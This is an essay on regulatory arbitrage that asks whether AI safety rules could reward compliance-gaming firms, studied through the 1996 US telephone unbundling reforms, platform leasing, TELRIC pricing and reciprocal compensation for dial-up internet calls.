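# Regulatory arbitrage under AI safety rules, and the precedent of telephone unbundling

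## Regulatory arbitrage, and the three kinds of AI rule in question

Regulatory arbitrage means profiting, without breaking a rule, from a gap between how the rule treats an activity and what the activity actually costs or does. Bankers and tax lawyers have practised it for about as long as banking rules and taxes have existed. Could the safety rules that governments are now drafting for artificial intelligence produce firms whose main skill is satisfying those rules?

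In 1996 the US Congress required the local telephone monopolies to open their networks to rivals, partly by leasing them out at regulated prices. Some entrants earned their margin more from those prices than from better service, and investors lost most of the money they put into the new carriers. People disagree about whether that history applies to AI, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by arbitrage and which AI rule they have in mind.

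### What counts as arbitrage

The term "regulatory arbitrage" has no settled scope. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces it to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation and finds that some writers now use it for any sort of legal avoidance. Murray thinks this loose usage encourages fatalism about regulation in general. In arguments about AI, the term often means a developer moving to a country with laxer rules. OpenAI has warned of arbitrage in this sense, though *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the warning with some scepticism.

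Most legal writers start from one of two definitions. Frank Partnoy, writing about financial derivatives in 1997, described transactions designed specifically to exploit differences between laws. Victor Fleischer, writing about corporate deals in 2010, emphasized the gap between a deal's economic substance and its regulatory treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, presents both definitions and repeats Fleischer's example of a company that could keep its managers in check more cheaply as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, though its business is the same in both places. Pollman also borrows the legal scholar Annelise Riles's distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits different laws in different places, and categorical arbitrage, which exploits different legal treatment of two things that do the same job. The fear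 that AI developers will move abroad is about jurisdictional arbitrage, while the telephone precedent mostly involves the categorical kind.

Ordinary financial arbitrage tends to close the price gap it exploits, because traders buy the cheaper version of an asset and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, points out that regulatory arbitrage does not work this way. Suppose capital rules add a cost of 1 per cent when a bank holds a $100 share, but half that when it holds a derivative that tracks the share exactly. The same economic position then costs $101 one way and $100.50 the other. Trading cannot close the fifty-cent gap because the rule creates it, so the gap lasts until somebody changes the rule. A firm that depends on such a gap can therefore do well for years and then lose its margin through one decision by a regulator or a court.

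Regulatory arbitrage is easy to confuse with evasion, which breaks the rule. The ride-hailing company Uber provides an example of each. Its classification of drivers as contractors was arbitrage, because it relied on a credible reading of an ambiguous category to avoid the costs of employment law. Uber also built a tool named Greyball, which showed a fake version of the app to officials who were gathering evidence against the company. That was, at the least, a means of evading enforcement. Plenty of conduct falls in between, and Pollman uses Leo Katz's word "avoision" for it. Partnoy objects to describing arbitrage as "perfectly legal", partly because regulators catch few violations and few cases reach a judge.

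*Corporations and regulators* (Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam, 2013) describes regulatory capture as the co-opting of a regulatory body by the companies it supervises. A company that has captured its regulator gets the rule rewritten or leniently enforced, whereas an arbitrageur takes the rule as it stands. Arbitrage can lead to capture, because a firm that profits from a rule has a strong reason to lobby for keeping it.

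Ordinary compliance cost is the time and money that a rule takes from everyone it covers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, estimated that the paperwork in its main order on the telephone reform, *Implementation of the Local Competition Provisions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1996), would take 1,529,620 hours a year. A quarter of those hours were for measuring whether the calls passing between companies' networks balanced. Almost nobody profits from such work. It becomes compliance navigation when a firm does it to obtain a favourable regulatory result rather than the outcome that the rule exists to secure.

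### Where the talent goes

The standard explanation of why a capable firm would put its best people on that comes from the economist William Baumol's *Entrepreneurship* (1990). Baumol treats entrepreneurs as people who pursue wealth and standing imaginatively and without much concern for the means. Societies differ in where the rewards lie, and so in how much of this effort goes into productive enterprise, such as better goods and cheaper methods, and how much into unproductive enterprise, which shifts wealth towards the entrepreneur without adding any.

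The historical evidence is striking but loose. Alexandria had a working steam engine by the first century BC and used it to open and close temple doors. The Romans, who admired wealth but not wealth from industry, had the water mill and made little use of it for centuries. By the early fourteenth century, after the rewards to industry had improved, 68 mills were running on less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Baumol concedes that history allows no controlled experiment and that historians dispute many of these accounts. A later test, *Testing Baumol*, confirmed the theory that institutions steer entrepreneurs towards markets or towards lobbying and lawsuits.

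Baumol's modern examples are litigation, takeovers and tax avoidance. When one court award can run to billions, a businessperson is tempted to choose lawyers over engineers as close advisers. The worry is that AI firms will likewise favor people who write safety paperwork over engineers. Baumol's remedy is to change the rewards, since policy has a poor record of changing what people want. But some antitrust suits protect competition and some takeovers remove bad managers, so a reform that stops the wasteful uses can also stop the useful ones.

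### A test, and a condition

The test of whether a firm is built on arbitrage is whether its revenue would survive if the regulator corrected the rule while customer demand stayed the same. Demand has to be held constant because firms also fail when demand collapses, which is not evidence of arbitrage.

Partnoy's derivative fails the test, because if the regulator charged both positions 1 per cent, nobody would have a regulatory reason to prefer the derivative, and a trading desk that sold it only for that reason would close. Amazon passes. It avoided sales tax for its first fifteen years, which gave it a price advantage of 8 to 10 per cent over local shops by the figure Pollman cites, and it kept growing after the advantage ended. Uber is a mixed case. Its low fares depended a good deal on classifying drivers as contractors, but riders also liked the app, the driver ratings and being able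 to get a car in the suburbs. New York's minimum wage for drivers, which raised their pay by about 23 per cent on average, closed part of the gap, and Uber still had a business. It is usually more useful to estimate the share of revenue that depends on the regulatory gap than to answer yes or no.

A weakness of the test is that judging what counts as "corrected" requires knowing what the right rule would be. Exchange-traded funds grew partly because the rules for mutual funds were costly. As Partnoy says, whether that was arbitrage against a sound rule or relief from a bad one depends on what one thinks of the mutual fund rules.

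Correcting a rule is also different from abolishing it. A garage that performs compulsory car inspections would lose revenue if the state dropped the requirement, but this does not make it an arbitrageur. If the state instead made the inspection a better measure of car safety, a good garage would keep its customers, while a garage that only knew how to get cars to pass would lose them.

When does arbitrage pay? Multiply the gap per unit by the volume, subtract the cost of exploiting the gap, and compare what is left with the return on putting the same money and people into the real activity:

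*g* × *q* − *c* > *r*

Here *g* is the gap per unit, *q* the number of units, *c* the cost of exploiting the gap and *r* the return on the real activity. Fleischer's condition is that the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs, or *g* × *q* > *c*. The *r* term reflects Baumol's point about relative rewards. With a fifty-cent gap and a legal bill of $1 million, the bank in Partnoy's example breaks even at two million shares. If the same staff and capital could have earned $500,000 in ordinary business, the bank needs three million shares to match that.

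The cost *c* covers more than legal fees. Fleischer's list of constraints includes anti-avoidance clauses, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and political goodwill, though he thinks the professional and ethical ones may be almost trivial in practice. Pollman adds public opinion. London refused Uber a new licence in 2017, citing Greyball among other failings, and the company got a short one in 2018 after it agreed to share traffic data and accept independent oversight of its British business. But public opinion can only constrain a company when people can see what it is doing, and very few people can read the technical evaluation of an AI model.

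As for *r*, there is some reason to think real safety work pays. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay the developer more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises safety spending. The model makes the strong assumption that these companies are all alike. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator who sets a minimum safety standard for the maker of a general-purpose model, for the specialists who adapt it, or for both. That standard applies to safety itself, but a real regulator has to apply a standard to something observable, such as a document or a test score, and *g* comes from the difference.

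Arbitrage can still be useful. When a firm spends money to avoid a rule, it reveals that complying would cost it more, which Partnoy counts as an informational benefit. Similarly, a regulator can learn that it has set a price badly from the number of firms that rush to take advantage of it. Sometimes the way around a rule is itself useful. Pollman's examples include mutagenic crops, which breeders developed to avoid strict rules on genetically modified ones. But Partnoy also cites an estimate that heavier regulation of banks explained more than half of the then recent growth in shadow banking, meaning lending outside the regulated banks. Regulators could see from this growth that the burden was heavy, but the lending had also moved to where they had less control over it.

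### Three kinds of AI rule

Under an approval rule, a developer may not release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, until a public authority consents. Many countries treat new medicines this way. The developer stands to gain permission to release the model, and any gap it could exploit would be between what the authority examines and what the model does once people are using it. An approval rule regulates the model rather than its uses, and Ball (2025) and a co-author identify the choice between the two as a central dispute in AI policy. Supporters of regulating uses want to spare developers the burden of licences and technical standards, while supporters of regulating models want developers to bear that burden so that everyone else can use AI as they see fit.

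Mandatory evaluation is a lighter requirement. Someone must test the model or review the developer's safety practices, but the developer may not need anyone's approval to go ahead. This creates a business for outside evaluators. Like the garage, they may get most of their customers because of the rule without being arbitrageurs. The rule becomes a problem if developers can satisfy it with an evaluation that reveals little, because then the cheapest and most agreeable evaluator wins the work.

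Mandatory access rules require a company to let others use or inspect something it owns, and it matters a great deal who gets access. Rivals given access, for example to data or to a model they can build products on, will sell something with it, and a regulator may have to set the price of access. This is closest to the telephone case, because a price set too low gives the rival a margin. Evaluators use access to look for faults and have nothing to resell, so the open questions are how much they may see and what they may publish. A government that demands access for inspection or national security earns no margin either, though the developer might still gain if having gone through the process counts in its favour later.

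Firms will adapt to whichever rule they face. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), when obligations rise with a system's assessed risk, companies can be expected to reduce their formal exposure more than their actual impact, move functions across organisational or national borders, and push risk on to downstream users. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri treats this as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, companies either change their products to comply or turn to arbitrage, and the government then tolerates some avoidance or extends its rules across borders. The profit condition above is a rough guide to whether a company will comply or turn to arbitrage.

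### The telephone network and the three routes into it

A local telephone network in the 1990s consisted of a wire (the local line, or "loop") from each home or office to a nearby exchange, a switch there that connected calls, and trunk lines between exchanges. In most areas one company, the incumbent, owned nearly all of this. The incumbent was usually one of the regional Bell companies. Incumbents still took about 94 per cent of local telephone revenue in 2000, according to the Justice Department's petition to the Supreme Court in *FCC v. Iowa Utils. Board* (2000).

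Competition had come earlier to long-distance calls, because a rival could lay its own cable between cities and pay the local company at each end to complete the call. This did not work for local calls. Even the largest competitor could not afford to duplicate the whole local network, and if a newcomer wired only a few streets, its customers could have called only one another. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 therefore required incumbents to connect their networks with those of the new entrants, known as competitive carriers or CLECs, which included long-distance companies as well as start-ups.

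The Act gave entrants three ways into the market. An entrant could build its own network and connect it to the incumbent's. It could lease parts of the incumbent's network, which the incumbent had to allow under a duty called unbundling. Or it could buy the incumbent's service at a wholesale discount and resell it under its own name. The FCC expected some firms to begin with resale and gradually install their own equipment, as MCI and Sprint had done in long distance. It declined to favour any route, saying "we look to the market, not to regulation, for the answer". But regulators set the prices for leasing and resale, and those prices decided whether an entrant using either route made money.

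Resale shows how a gap can arise. The discount was supposed to equal what the incumbent saved by not having to market the service and bill the customer, and the FCC offered the states a default range of 17 to 25 per cent. On a $20-a-month line, the reseller would pay between $15 and $16.60. Suppose the incumbent really saved $3 a month and the state set the discount at $5. The reseller would then gain $2 a month on each line that did not come from its own efficiency, and it would lose that gain if the state corrected the discount.

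The FCC required incumbents to offer seven parts of their networks for lease, including the local line, the switch and the trunks between exchanges, at prices based on the current cost of providing them. Entrants could combine the parts as they chose. A firm could lease all of them and sell a complete telephone service without owning any network, an arrangement the industry came to call the platform, or UNE-P.

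## Renting the whole telephone network, 1996 to 2005

After the Act passed, it took three years of rule-making and litigation before an entrant could count on renting all the parts of the network together as one working line. It took a few more years for the rent to fall to about half the retail price.

### How the parts became a platform

The Act required an incumbent to lease parts of its network, which it called "network elements", to any carrier that asked. The incumbent had to provide access at any technically feasible point, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and in a form that let the entrant combine the parts. Congress limited this duty by requiring the FCC to consider, before adding a part to the list of those that had to be leased, whether going without it would "impair" the entrant's ability to offer service.

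The FCC read impairment loosely, counting any added cost or loss of quality without asking whether the entrant could get the part elsewhere. Nearly every part of the network passes that test, because renting at a regulated price is almost always cheaper than buying. A stricter test would probably have separated local lines, which no entrant could afford to duplicate, from switches, which anyone can buy.

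The Act said that lease prices should reflect cost but left the FCC to decide whose cost. The FCC chose a method called TELRIC, or total element long-run incremental cost. Under TELRIC, a state commission ignores what the incumbent actually spent. It assumes the cheapest network that the best available technology could build around the incumbent's existing exchange buildings, estimates what each part would cost to own and run, and adds a share of overheads. Ignoring past spending is sensible enough, because equipment loses value. Beard, Ford and Klein point out in *The Financial Implications of the UNE-Platform* that a 100-megahertz computer bought for $1,000 a few years earlier was no longer worth that much.

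But nobody could inspect the imaginary network, so the price came from a model, and each side submitted its own. Ellig and Taylor report in *What Did the Unbundled Network Element Platform Cost?* that in Virginia, Verizon proposed $22 a month for a local line, while AT&T and WorldCom, the owner of MCI, proposed $6.50.

TELRIC can also set rents too low when equipment prices are falling. Suppose a switch costs $100 and the price of an equivalent new one falls by 11 per cent a year, the rate assumed in the FCC's cost model. Two years later the ideal replacement costs $79. If the state resets the rent at that point, the incumbent collects rent on $79 for a machine that cost it $100. A firm in a competitive market would anticipate this and charge more in the early years. The economists David Mandy and William Sharkey calculated in an FCC working paper that switching prices should have been 50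 per cent higher than the model's to account for this.

The Princeton economist Robert Willig answered in *Investment Is Appropriately Stimulated by TELRIC* that TELRIC by definition includes depreciation that allows for obsolescence and a return that allows for risk. He was right about the definition, but the state commissions may not have used the right depreciation in their models, and in 2003 the FCC itself concluded that it needed to clarify both depreciation and the cost of capital.

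Two further rules let an entrant lease the whole network preassembled, as a platform. The FCC declined to require that an entrant own any equipment, and it forbade incumbents to separate elements that were already connected. A federal appeals court struck down the second rule in 1997, reasoning that nobody would use the Act's resale route if leasing gave them the same finished service at a price based on cost. In January 1999 the U.S. Supreme Court restored the rule in *AT&T Corp. et al. v. Iowa Utilities Board et al*, because nothing in the Act required incumbents to hand over the network in pieces.

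An entrant that leased only the line needed a "hot cut", in which a technician disconnected the customer's wire from the incumbent's switch and connected it to the entrant's. If the entrant leased the platform instead, the wire stayed where it was, and little changed except which company billed the customer.

### What a rented line earned

Regulators set the resale discount at 15 to 25 per cent off the retail price. Analysts put the average discount on the platform at about 50 per cent in 2003, a figure that Hazlett (2006) cites in *Rivalrous Telecommunications Networks With and Without Mandatory Sharing*. The bill below uses these discounts, with 20 per cent as the middle of the resale range, but the $34 retail price and the $8 for billing and customer service are invented.

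| One line, per month (illustrative) | Plain resale, 20% off | Leased platform, 50% off |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays the entrant | $34.00 | $34.00 |
| Entrant pays the incumbent | $27.20 | $17.00 |
| Billing and customer service | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Left for the entrant | –$1.20 | $9.00 |

The $17 is close to the $15.67 average platform rent that Ellig and Taylor report for July 2003. AT&T had tried plain resale and found within a year of the Act that it lost money at a discount of about 17 per cent. Resold lines peaked at 5.4 million in December 2000, by the incumbents' count, and fell to 1.6 million by June 2004.

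The entrant's margin of $9 a month also has to cover the cost of winning the customer, and customers did not stay long. Beard and colleagues use a WorldCom estimate that about 6.7 per cent of platform customers left each month, which means an average stay of 15 months. The entrant in the example therefore has $135 per customer to spend on advertising and sign-up offers, or $60 if it undercuts the incumbent by $5 a month.

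Actual rents could also be much higher than the headline average. Z-Tel, a platform carrier operating in 46 states, paid about $24.43 a line each month once one-off charges were included, while the investment bank UBS's figures imply $17.67 on the same basis. At Z-Tel's rent the entrant in the example keeps $1.57. (Ford was Z-Tel's chief economist, and a carrier that wants lower rents has an interest in showing high ones. Its customers probably also used the telephone more than most, and so paid larger bills.)

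Entrants made very little on basic service, because states tended to keep basic residential rates low, often below cost, and make up the difference from business customers and other charges. California cut the platform rent by 39 per cent in May 2002, to $13.97, but at the end of 2003 AT&T was still charging more for a basic line there than the incumbent, SBC. Entrants made their money on packages that added long distance, voicemail and call waiting. This suited AT&T and MCI, which already had long-distance customers to sell to. Renting the platform also let long-distance companies avoid part of a second regulated price, the per-minute access charge they paid local companies on each call, by becoming the customer's local company themselves.

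The 50 per cent discount alone does not show how much of the platform margin was regulatory arbitrage, because that depends on the incumbent's efficient cost of providing the line. If that cost was $17 in the example, the other half of the retail price was retailing cost and monopoly profit, and an entrant that competed for it was doing what Congress wanted. If the efficient cost was $25, then $8 of the entrant's $9 monthly margin came from a lease price that was too low. At the right price it would have kept $1 a month, far too little to pay for winning the customer.

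Estimates of the true cost differ about as much as that. Clarke, Hassett and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Economic Gains from Telecom Competition*, put it at $15.10 a month on average and said that actual rents were 27.9 per cent too high. They took the results of a 1998 FCC model and cut them by 5 per cent a year. AT&T employed Clarke and paid for part of the work. Mandy's and Sharkey's work on switches suggests the opposite. Incumbents complained that state commissions chose inputs that would give AT&T what SBC's president called "the 45% margin it demands". An earlier paper by Beard and Ford found that many commissions set rents about halfway between forward-looking cost and that cost plus the average retail margin, which would make the rents generous to the incumbent. Rents for switches were probably too low. For the platform as a whole, the evidence does not show how large the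 gap was, and it must have varied a good deal from state to state.

### The option to wait

Entrants also rented lines by the month, so they could see how the business went and return a line if they no longer wanted it. Critics of the rules argued that the right to return a line was worth a lot and that incumbents had to provide it for free. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the argument works.

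Suppose a new line costs $1,000 to build, and the spending can't be reversed. Demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. The line will earn $1,500 over its life if demand is strong and $600 if it is weak. A company that builds now can expect to earn $1,050, a gain of $50, so it builds.

Suppose the company can instead lease the line by the month, at a rent that totals $1,000 over the line's life. If demand is strong, it keeps the lease and gains $500. If demand is weak, it returns the line and loses next to nothing. Its expected gain is $250, five times what it would expect from building. The extra $200 comes from the incumbent, which recovers its $1,000 when demand is strong but is left with a line worth $600 when demand is weak. To break even, the incumbent would have to charge a rent that totals $1,400 in the strong case, 40 per cent above cost. At that rent the company's expected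 gain falls to $50, the same as from building, so it has no reason to prefer leasing.

Crandall, Ingraham and Singer (2004), in *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment*, compare the entrant's position to holding a call option on a share, which lets the holder buy if the price rises and walk away if it falls. They argue that TELRIC left out the value of this option. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that, accounting for this option, the right price was 2.35 times the TELRIC rate for the links between exchanges and 1.23 times for the ports on a switch.

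The argument is sound, but its force depends on how uncertain demand was. Platform carriers mostly rented old copper lines to houses where demand for a telephone had been steady for decades, so the option to hand back such a line was worth little. The option is worth far more on a new fibre network that customers may not want. The FCC drew roughly this distinction in February 2003, when it exempted new fibre from most of the leasing duty.

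A free option is also worth less to its holder when everybody has one. Hazlett and Havenner (2003), in *The Arbitrage Mirage*, point out that if the rules remove the barriers to entry, entrants will compete until the value of the option falls to zero. The gap between rent and retail price then goes to customers as discounts or is spent on advertising. There is some evidence for this. In June 2004 the brokerage Legg Mason valued AT&T's local residential business, which had more than four million platform lines, at essentially nothing.

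### Long distance in exchange for low rents

Rents fell partly because the Bell companies wanted to sell long-distance service in their own regions, which they had been unable to do since the break-up of AT&T in 1984. Section 271 of the 1996 Act allowed it, state by state, once regulators agreed that the local market was open to competition.

Approval was very valuable to a Bell company, and regulators used it to get concessions. According to Hazlett, the compromises that led to approval included much better leasing terms for entrants, and platform lines then grew rapidly. Verizon won the first approval, for New York, in December 1999, and SBC won the second, for Texas, in June 2000. The remaining states followed by 2004. James Eisner, of the FCC, and the economist Dale Lehman found that approval was associated with 260,000 to 336,000 more lines served through leased parts. According to Beard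 and colleagues, Verizon told the FCC that states had made TELRIC pricing a condition of approval. The average platform rent fell from $18.95 in January 2002 to $15.67 in July 2003, while the last large group of states was going through the process.

A Bell company seeking approval had a reason to accept a lower rent than it would otherwise have argued its costs justified, and a state commission had a reason to ask for one. Once the Bell had its approval, it had a strong reason to challenge that rent. Entrants' margins therefore depended on a political settlement that the Bell would soon want to undo.

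### Renting or building

Congress and the FCC hoped that entrants would lease only until they had enough customers to justify building their own networks. But Crandall and colleagues report from FCC data that the leased share of entrants' lines rose from 23.9 per cent in December 1999 to 55.4 per cent in December 2002, and by then about seven in ten of the leased lines included use of the incumbent's switch.

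In 2004 entrants had about 29 million lines and incumbents about 152 million. Of the entrants' lines, about 16 million were on the platform, 2 million were resale, 4 million used the incumbent's wire with the entrant's own switch, and 7 million ran over competing networks, including about 3 million that belonged to cable companies. Excluding cable, the lines that entrants owned fell from 4.1 million at the end of 2000 to 3.2 million in mid-2003.

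Hazlett, whose essay extends work he did for the US Chamber of Commerce and who had also filed evidence for Verizon, emphasizes that entrants' own non-cable lines fell as platform lines grew. The correlation between the two was –0.997 from late 2000 to mid-2003. This is very weak evidence that one caused the other, because any two series that move steadily in opposite directions will correlate almost perfectly, whatever drives them. The counts are also half-yearly, so there are only a handful of points. The telecom crash was reducing the money available for construction in those years, so some entrants may have rented because they could no longer afford to build.

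Hazlett has a better test, which found that the number of platform lines in one period did not help predict the number of entrant-owned lines in the next. This is evidence against the stepping stone, but not evidence that renting did harm. He also notes that cable companies added only 156,000 telephone households in 2003 but more than 1.9 million in 2005, after the leasing rules had collapsed. The collapse may have contributed to this growth, but internet telephony was also getting cheaper (the cable company Cox put its capital cost per customer at under $300, against just over $500 for the older technology), and Comcast had stopped marketing telephone service when it bought AT&T's cable business in 2002.

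### What the state comparisons found

Each state commission set its own rents, so economists could compare states to help separate the effect of rents from national trends. Economists on both sides of the debate did this, usually with a backer's money or data.

Crandall and colleagues compared the ratio of entrants' own lines to leased lines in each state with the ratio of the rent to the cost of building a line. Using FCC line counts for December 2001 to December 2002, they found that where the rent was 10 per cent higher relative to cost, the ratio of owned to leased lines was about 5 to 9 per cent higher. With counts for 2000 and 2001 supplied by the Bell companies, the effect was about 16 per cent when they measured cost by incumbents' past spending, and close to zero when they first tried the FCC's cost model. The paper names no sponsor. Crandall was at the Brookings Institution, and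 his co-authors worked for consulting firms.

The ratio of owned to leased lines can fall even when entrants build just as much. If entrants in a state own 100,000 lines and lease 100,000, and a cut in the rent leads them to lease another 100,000 without cancelling any construction, the ratio halves. The result therefore shows that cheap leasing leads to more leasing, which few people doubted. Crandall and colleagues concede that it cannot rule out renting first and building later, so they also looked at how the ratio changed over time, and found the same pattern. But the change in a ratio has the same defect. Eisner and Lehman's study is better evidence of crowding out, because it counts owned lines directly. In data for 1997 to 2000, lower rents were associated with fewer lines on entrants' own facilities but, oddly, not with more leased lines.

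Willig and three co-authors studied how rents related to the incumbents' own investment in each state, controlling for demand, construction costs and the type of regulation. AT&T filed their study with the FCC. A 1 per cent lower rent was associated with 2.1 to 2.9 per cent more investment by the incumbent. Their explanation is that a monopolist holds back investment because new capacity competes with its old capacity, but no longer has this reason once rivals would take the business anyway. In a second stage, they found that low rents were associated with more activity by entrants, which was in turn associated with more investment by incumbents.

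The average platform rent fell by 17 per cent between January 2002 and July 2003, which on Willig's figures implies roughly 36 to 49 per cent more investment by the incumbents. Their capital spending fell instead. The crash could have hidden some of an effect that large, but hardly all of it. More likely, the comparison picked up other differences between the states. Those that pushed rents down most included New York, California and Illinois, where large, dense markets attract investment for other reasons, and a cross-section can control only for the differences its designers thought to measure.

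Hassett and Kotlikoff (2002), in *The Role of Competition in Stimulating Telecom Investment*, often appear on the same side as Willig, but their results come from a computer model in which incumbents, entrants and cable companies compete over time. In some simulations, entry raised investment by 40 to 60 per cent and cut local prices by about 30 per cent. AT&T paid for part of this work as well. Such a model can show that the argument for leasing is internally consistent, but not that leasing had these effects in practice.

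Clarke's group later ran a successor model across 3,108 counties and predicted $71 billion of extra telecom spending over five years if rents fell to the true TELRIC level. Ellig and Taylor reasonably objected that by August 2004 rents had already fallen most of the way, to $16 or $17, without the predicted boom in spending. In the model, customers can also end up worse off than under the old monopoly if a state stops regulating retail prices at the first sign of competition while rents are still too high for entrants to compete widely.

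Defenders of leasing also cite the investment boom. By Hassett and Kotlikoff's figures, incumbents' investment rose from $18.0 billion in 1995 to $28.1 billion in 2001. But there were hardly any platform lines before 1999, so the platform cannot have caused most of that rise, and critics cannot blame it for much that went wrong before 2000.

The two camps contradict each other less than they thought, since one measured how entrants got their lines and the other measured how much incumbents spent. Low rents could have both discouraged entrants from building their own lines and spurred incumbents to invest. The first effect has reasonable support, mainly from Eisner and Lehman. The second lacks such support, but so does the claim that leasing reduced incumbents' investment in their networks. Ellig and Taylor, who opposed the platform, could find no study in a scholarly journal that showed such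 a reduction.

### Cheaper telephone service

The platform brought prices down. Surveys by lobbying coalitions in Illinois and Michigan found that entrants charged less than the incumbent for a typical package of local, long-distance and extra services, by $11.87 a month in Illinois and $8.02 in Michigan. Yale Braunstein, of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that platform competition was saving residential customers $345 million to $625 million a year in California and $133 million to $217 million in New Jersey. Clarke and colleagues say that local bills fell by as much as a third in states that cut the rents entrants paid.

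These figures are almost certainly too high. Ellig and Taylor object that the studies credit the platform with every price cut, including those that came from cable, mobile telephones and the falling cost of long distance. Braunstein often used the incumbent's prices from the year before for services bought separately to estimate what customers would have paid without the platform, so his estimates count the ordinary saving from buying a package as a benefit of regulation. The platform still deserves a good share of the credit, because it was the only practical way for AT&T or MCI to sell local service to most homes, and their packages gave the incumbents competing offers to match.

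Ellig and Taylor complain that the same money could have benefited consumers more. Households keep their telephone lines at almost any price, but they make more long-distance calls when the calls are cheaper. Ellig and Taylor estimate that if regulators had cut the charges on long-distance calls instead of forcing down platform rents, consumers would have gained up to $3.3 billion more in 2003, because the entrants would not have kept any of the transfer. The estimate is rough because it starts from the same price surveys that they criticise, but the reasoning seems sound.

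### The courts, and the end of the platform

Courts upheld the pricing method but repeatedly rejected the list of parts. In the same 1999 decision that let entrants lease the network preassembled, the Supreme Court threw out the FCC's list because the agency had given no real substance to the word "impair" and had not considered whether entrants could get the parts elsewhere. The FCC issued a new list that November.

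In May 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the incumbents' challenge to TELRIC in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* and upheld the method, including its use of a hypothetical network. Within two weeks the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's new list of network elements that incumbents had to lease. That was the first of two cases that the United States Telecom Association, the incumbents' trade body, brought against the FCC. The courts wanted a definition of impairment that was tied to natural monopoly or that weighed the costs of forced leasing against its benefits.

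The FCC tried a third time in 2003, leaving state commissions to decide where entrants needed the incumbent's switches. In March 2004, in the second Telecom Association case, the same appeals court struck that down too, holding that the FCC could not pass the decision to the states. On 9 June the government announced that it would not appeal. That December the FCC found that entrants could manage without the incumbents' switches, since many had installed their own and hot cuts had become more reliable. This ended the platform, which depended on the switches, but existing customers could stay on it for a year at an extra dollar per line each month.

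Investors in the Bell companies barely reacted. Hazlett calculates that the shares of the three largest moved 0.13 per cent relative to the market over the three weeks in June 2004 when the old rules ended. The March ruling had probably prepared investors, but their small reaction also suggests that the platform had been costing the Bells less than their executives said, or that investors were already more worried about cable and mobile telephones.

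AT&T and MCI quickly made plans to stop selling the service. This comes close to a direct test of whether their business depended on arbitrage, although the FCC abolished part of the rule rather than correcting a price, and customers were already moving to mobile telephones. Entrants could still lease the local line at TELRIC rates and connect it to their own switches, and about four million lines already worked that way. AT&T talked that summer about moving its customers to this arrangement, but pulled out of numerous markets instead. SBC bought AT&T in November 2005 and took its name, and Verizon completed its purchase of MCI in January 2006.

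## Being paid to receive calls: dial-up internet and reciprocal compensation

The platform carriers at least sold telephone service to households. Other entrants did well with hardly any household customers, because they earned their money by receiving calls from the incumbents' customers.

When a customer of one local company calls a customer of another, the second company does part of the work. The 1996 Act therefore provides for reciprocal compensation, a usually per-minute fee that the caller's company pays to the company that delivers the call. Regulators based the fee on the incumbent's average costs, and entrants generally collected the same rate that they paid. If calls flow about equally in both directions, the rate hardly matters because the payments roughly cancel. Two companies that send each other a million minutes a month at 0.3 cents a minute each owe the other $3,000. But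 if one of them delivers eighteen million minutes and sends back one million, it collects $54,000 and pays $3,000.

Dial-up internet access produced this kind of imbalance. In the late 1990s a home computer usually reached the internet by making a local telephone call to an internet provider's modems, and the provider never called back. The calls were also long. At a hearing of the House Committee on Commerce, *Exempt from Reciprocal Compensation Requirements Telecommunications Traffic to the Internet* (2000), Representative Billy Tauzin put the average internet session at 32 minutes, compared with four or five at most for an ordinary call. Households generally paid flat monthly fees for local calls and internet service, and the FCC had exempted internet providers from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. So only the caller's telephone company paid by the minute, and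 it could not control how long the call lasted or which company delivered it.

New carriers soon realised that "they could make a great deal of easy money" by signing up internet providers, as Judge Berzon wrote in *AT&T Communications v. Pac-West Telecomm* (2011).

### What one line earned

If callers keep one of an internet provider's lines busy for 600 minutes a day, or about nineteen average sessions, the line receives 18,000 minutes of calls a month.

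| Fee per minute | Monthly income from the line |
|---|---|
| 0.5 cents (illustrative early rate) | $90.00 |
| 0.3 cents (Bell Atlantic's contract with the carrier Level 3, 1999) | $54.00 |
| 0.15 cents (federal cap from June 2001, first six months) | $27.00 |
| 0.10 cents (cap for the next eighteen months) | $18.00 |
| 0.07 cents (cap after that) | $12.60 |

How much of the $54 was profit depends on what it cost to deliver the calls, and the FCC never made a finding on that. There is good reason to think, though, that a fee based on average costs was too high for these calls. Part of the cost of a call comes at the start, when the switches set up the connection. Suppose, to invent some figures, that set-up costs 1 cent and each minute after that costs 0.1 cents. A four-minute conversation then costs 1.4 cents, or 0.35 cents a minute, and a regulator who bases the fee on conversations of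 that length will set it at 0.35 cents a minute. At that rate, a 32-minute internet call costs 4.2 cents to deliver and earns 11.2 cents. The economist William Taylor made this argument for Verizon. The FCC replied that regulators could remove any overpayment by setting a separate charge for set-up.

Because entrants competed for internet providers, some of the margin went to the providers. SBC told the FCC that one entrant gave free service to providers who installed their equipment in its switching centres, and that others offered providers a share of the fees. Verizon cited an entrant that gave free long-distance calls to dial-up customers but not to people who used cable or DSL, which generated no fees. Some internet providers tried to become telephone companies to collect the fees directly.

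A few people went further and faked the calls. Tauzin said he had read about a carrier that set up 93 telephones in a horse barn and left them connected for about 23 hours a day. The story may not be true, but at 0.3 cents a minute, such a barn would have earned about $11,500 a month.

Tauzin had also heard that incumbents sometimes paid out more in fees than they collected from the customers who made the calls. This is possible, but only for heavy users. At 0.3 cents a minute, a household that went online for one average session a day would have cost its telephone company $2.88 a month. A household online for four hours a day would have cost $21.60, more than many households paid for a basic line.

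### The Commission's findings, and the case for the entrants

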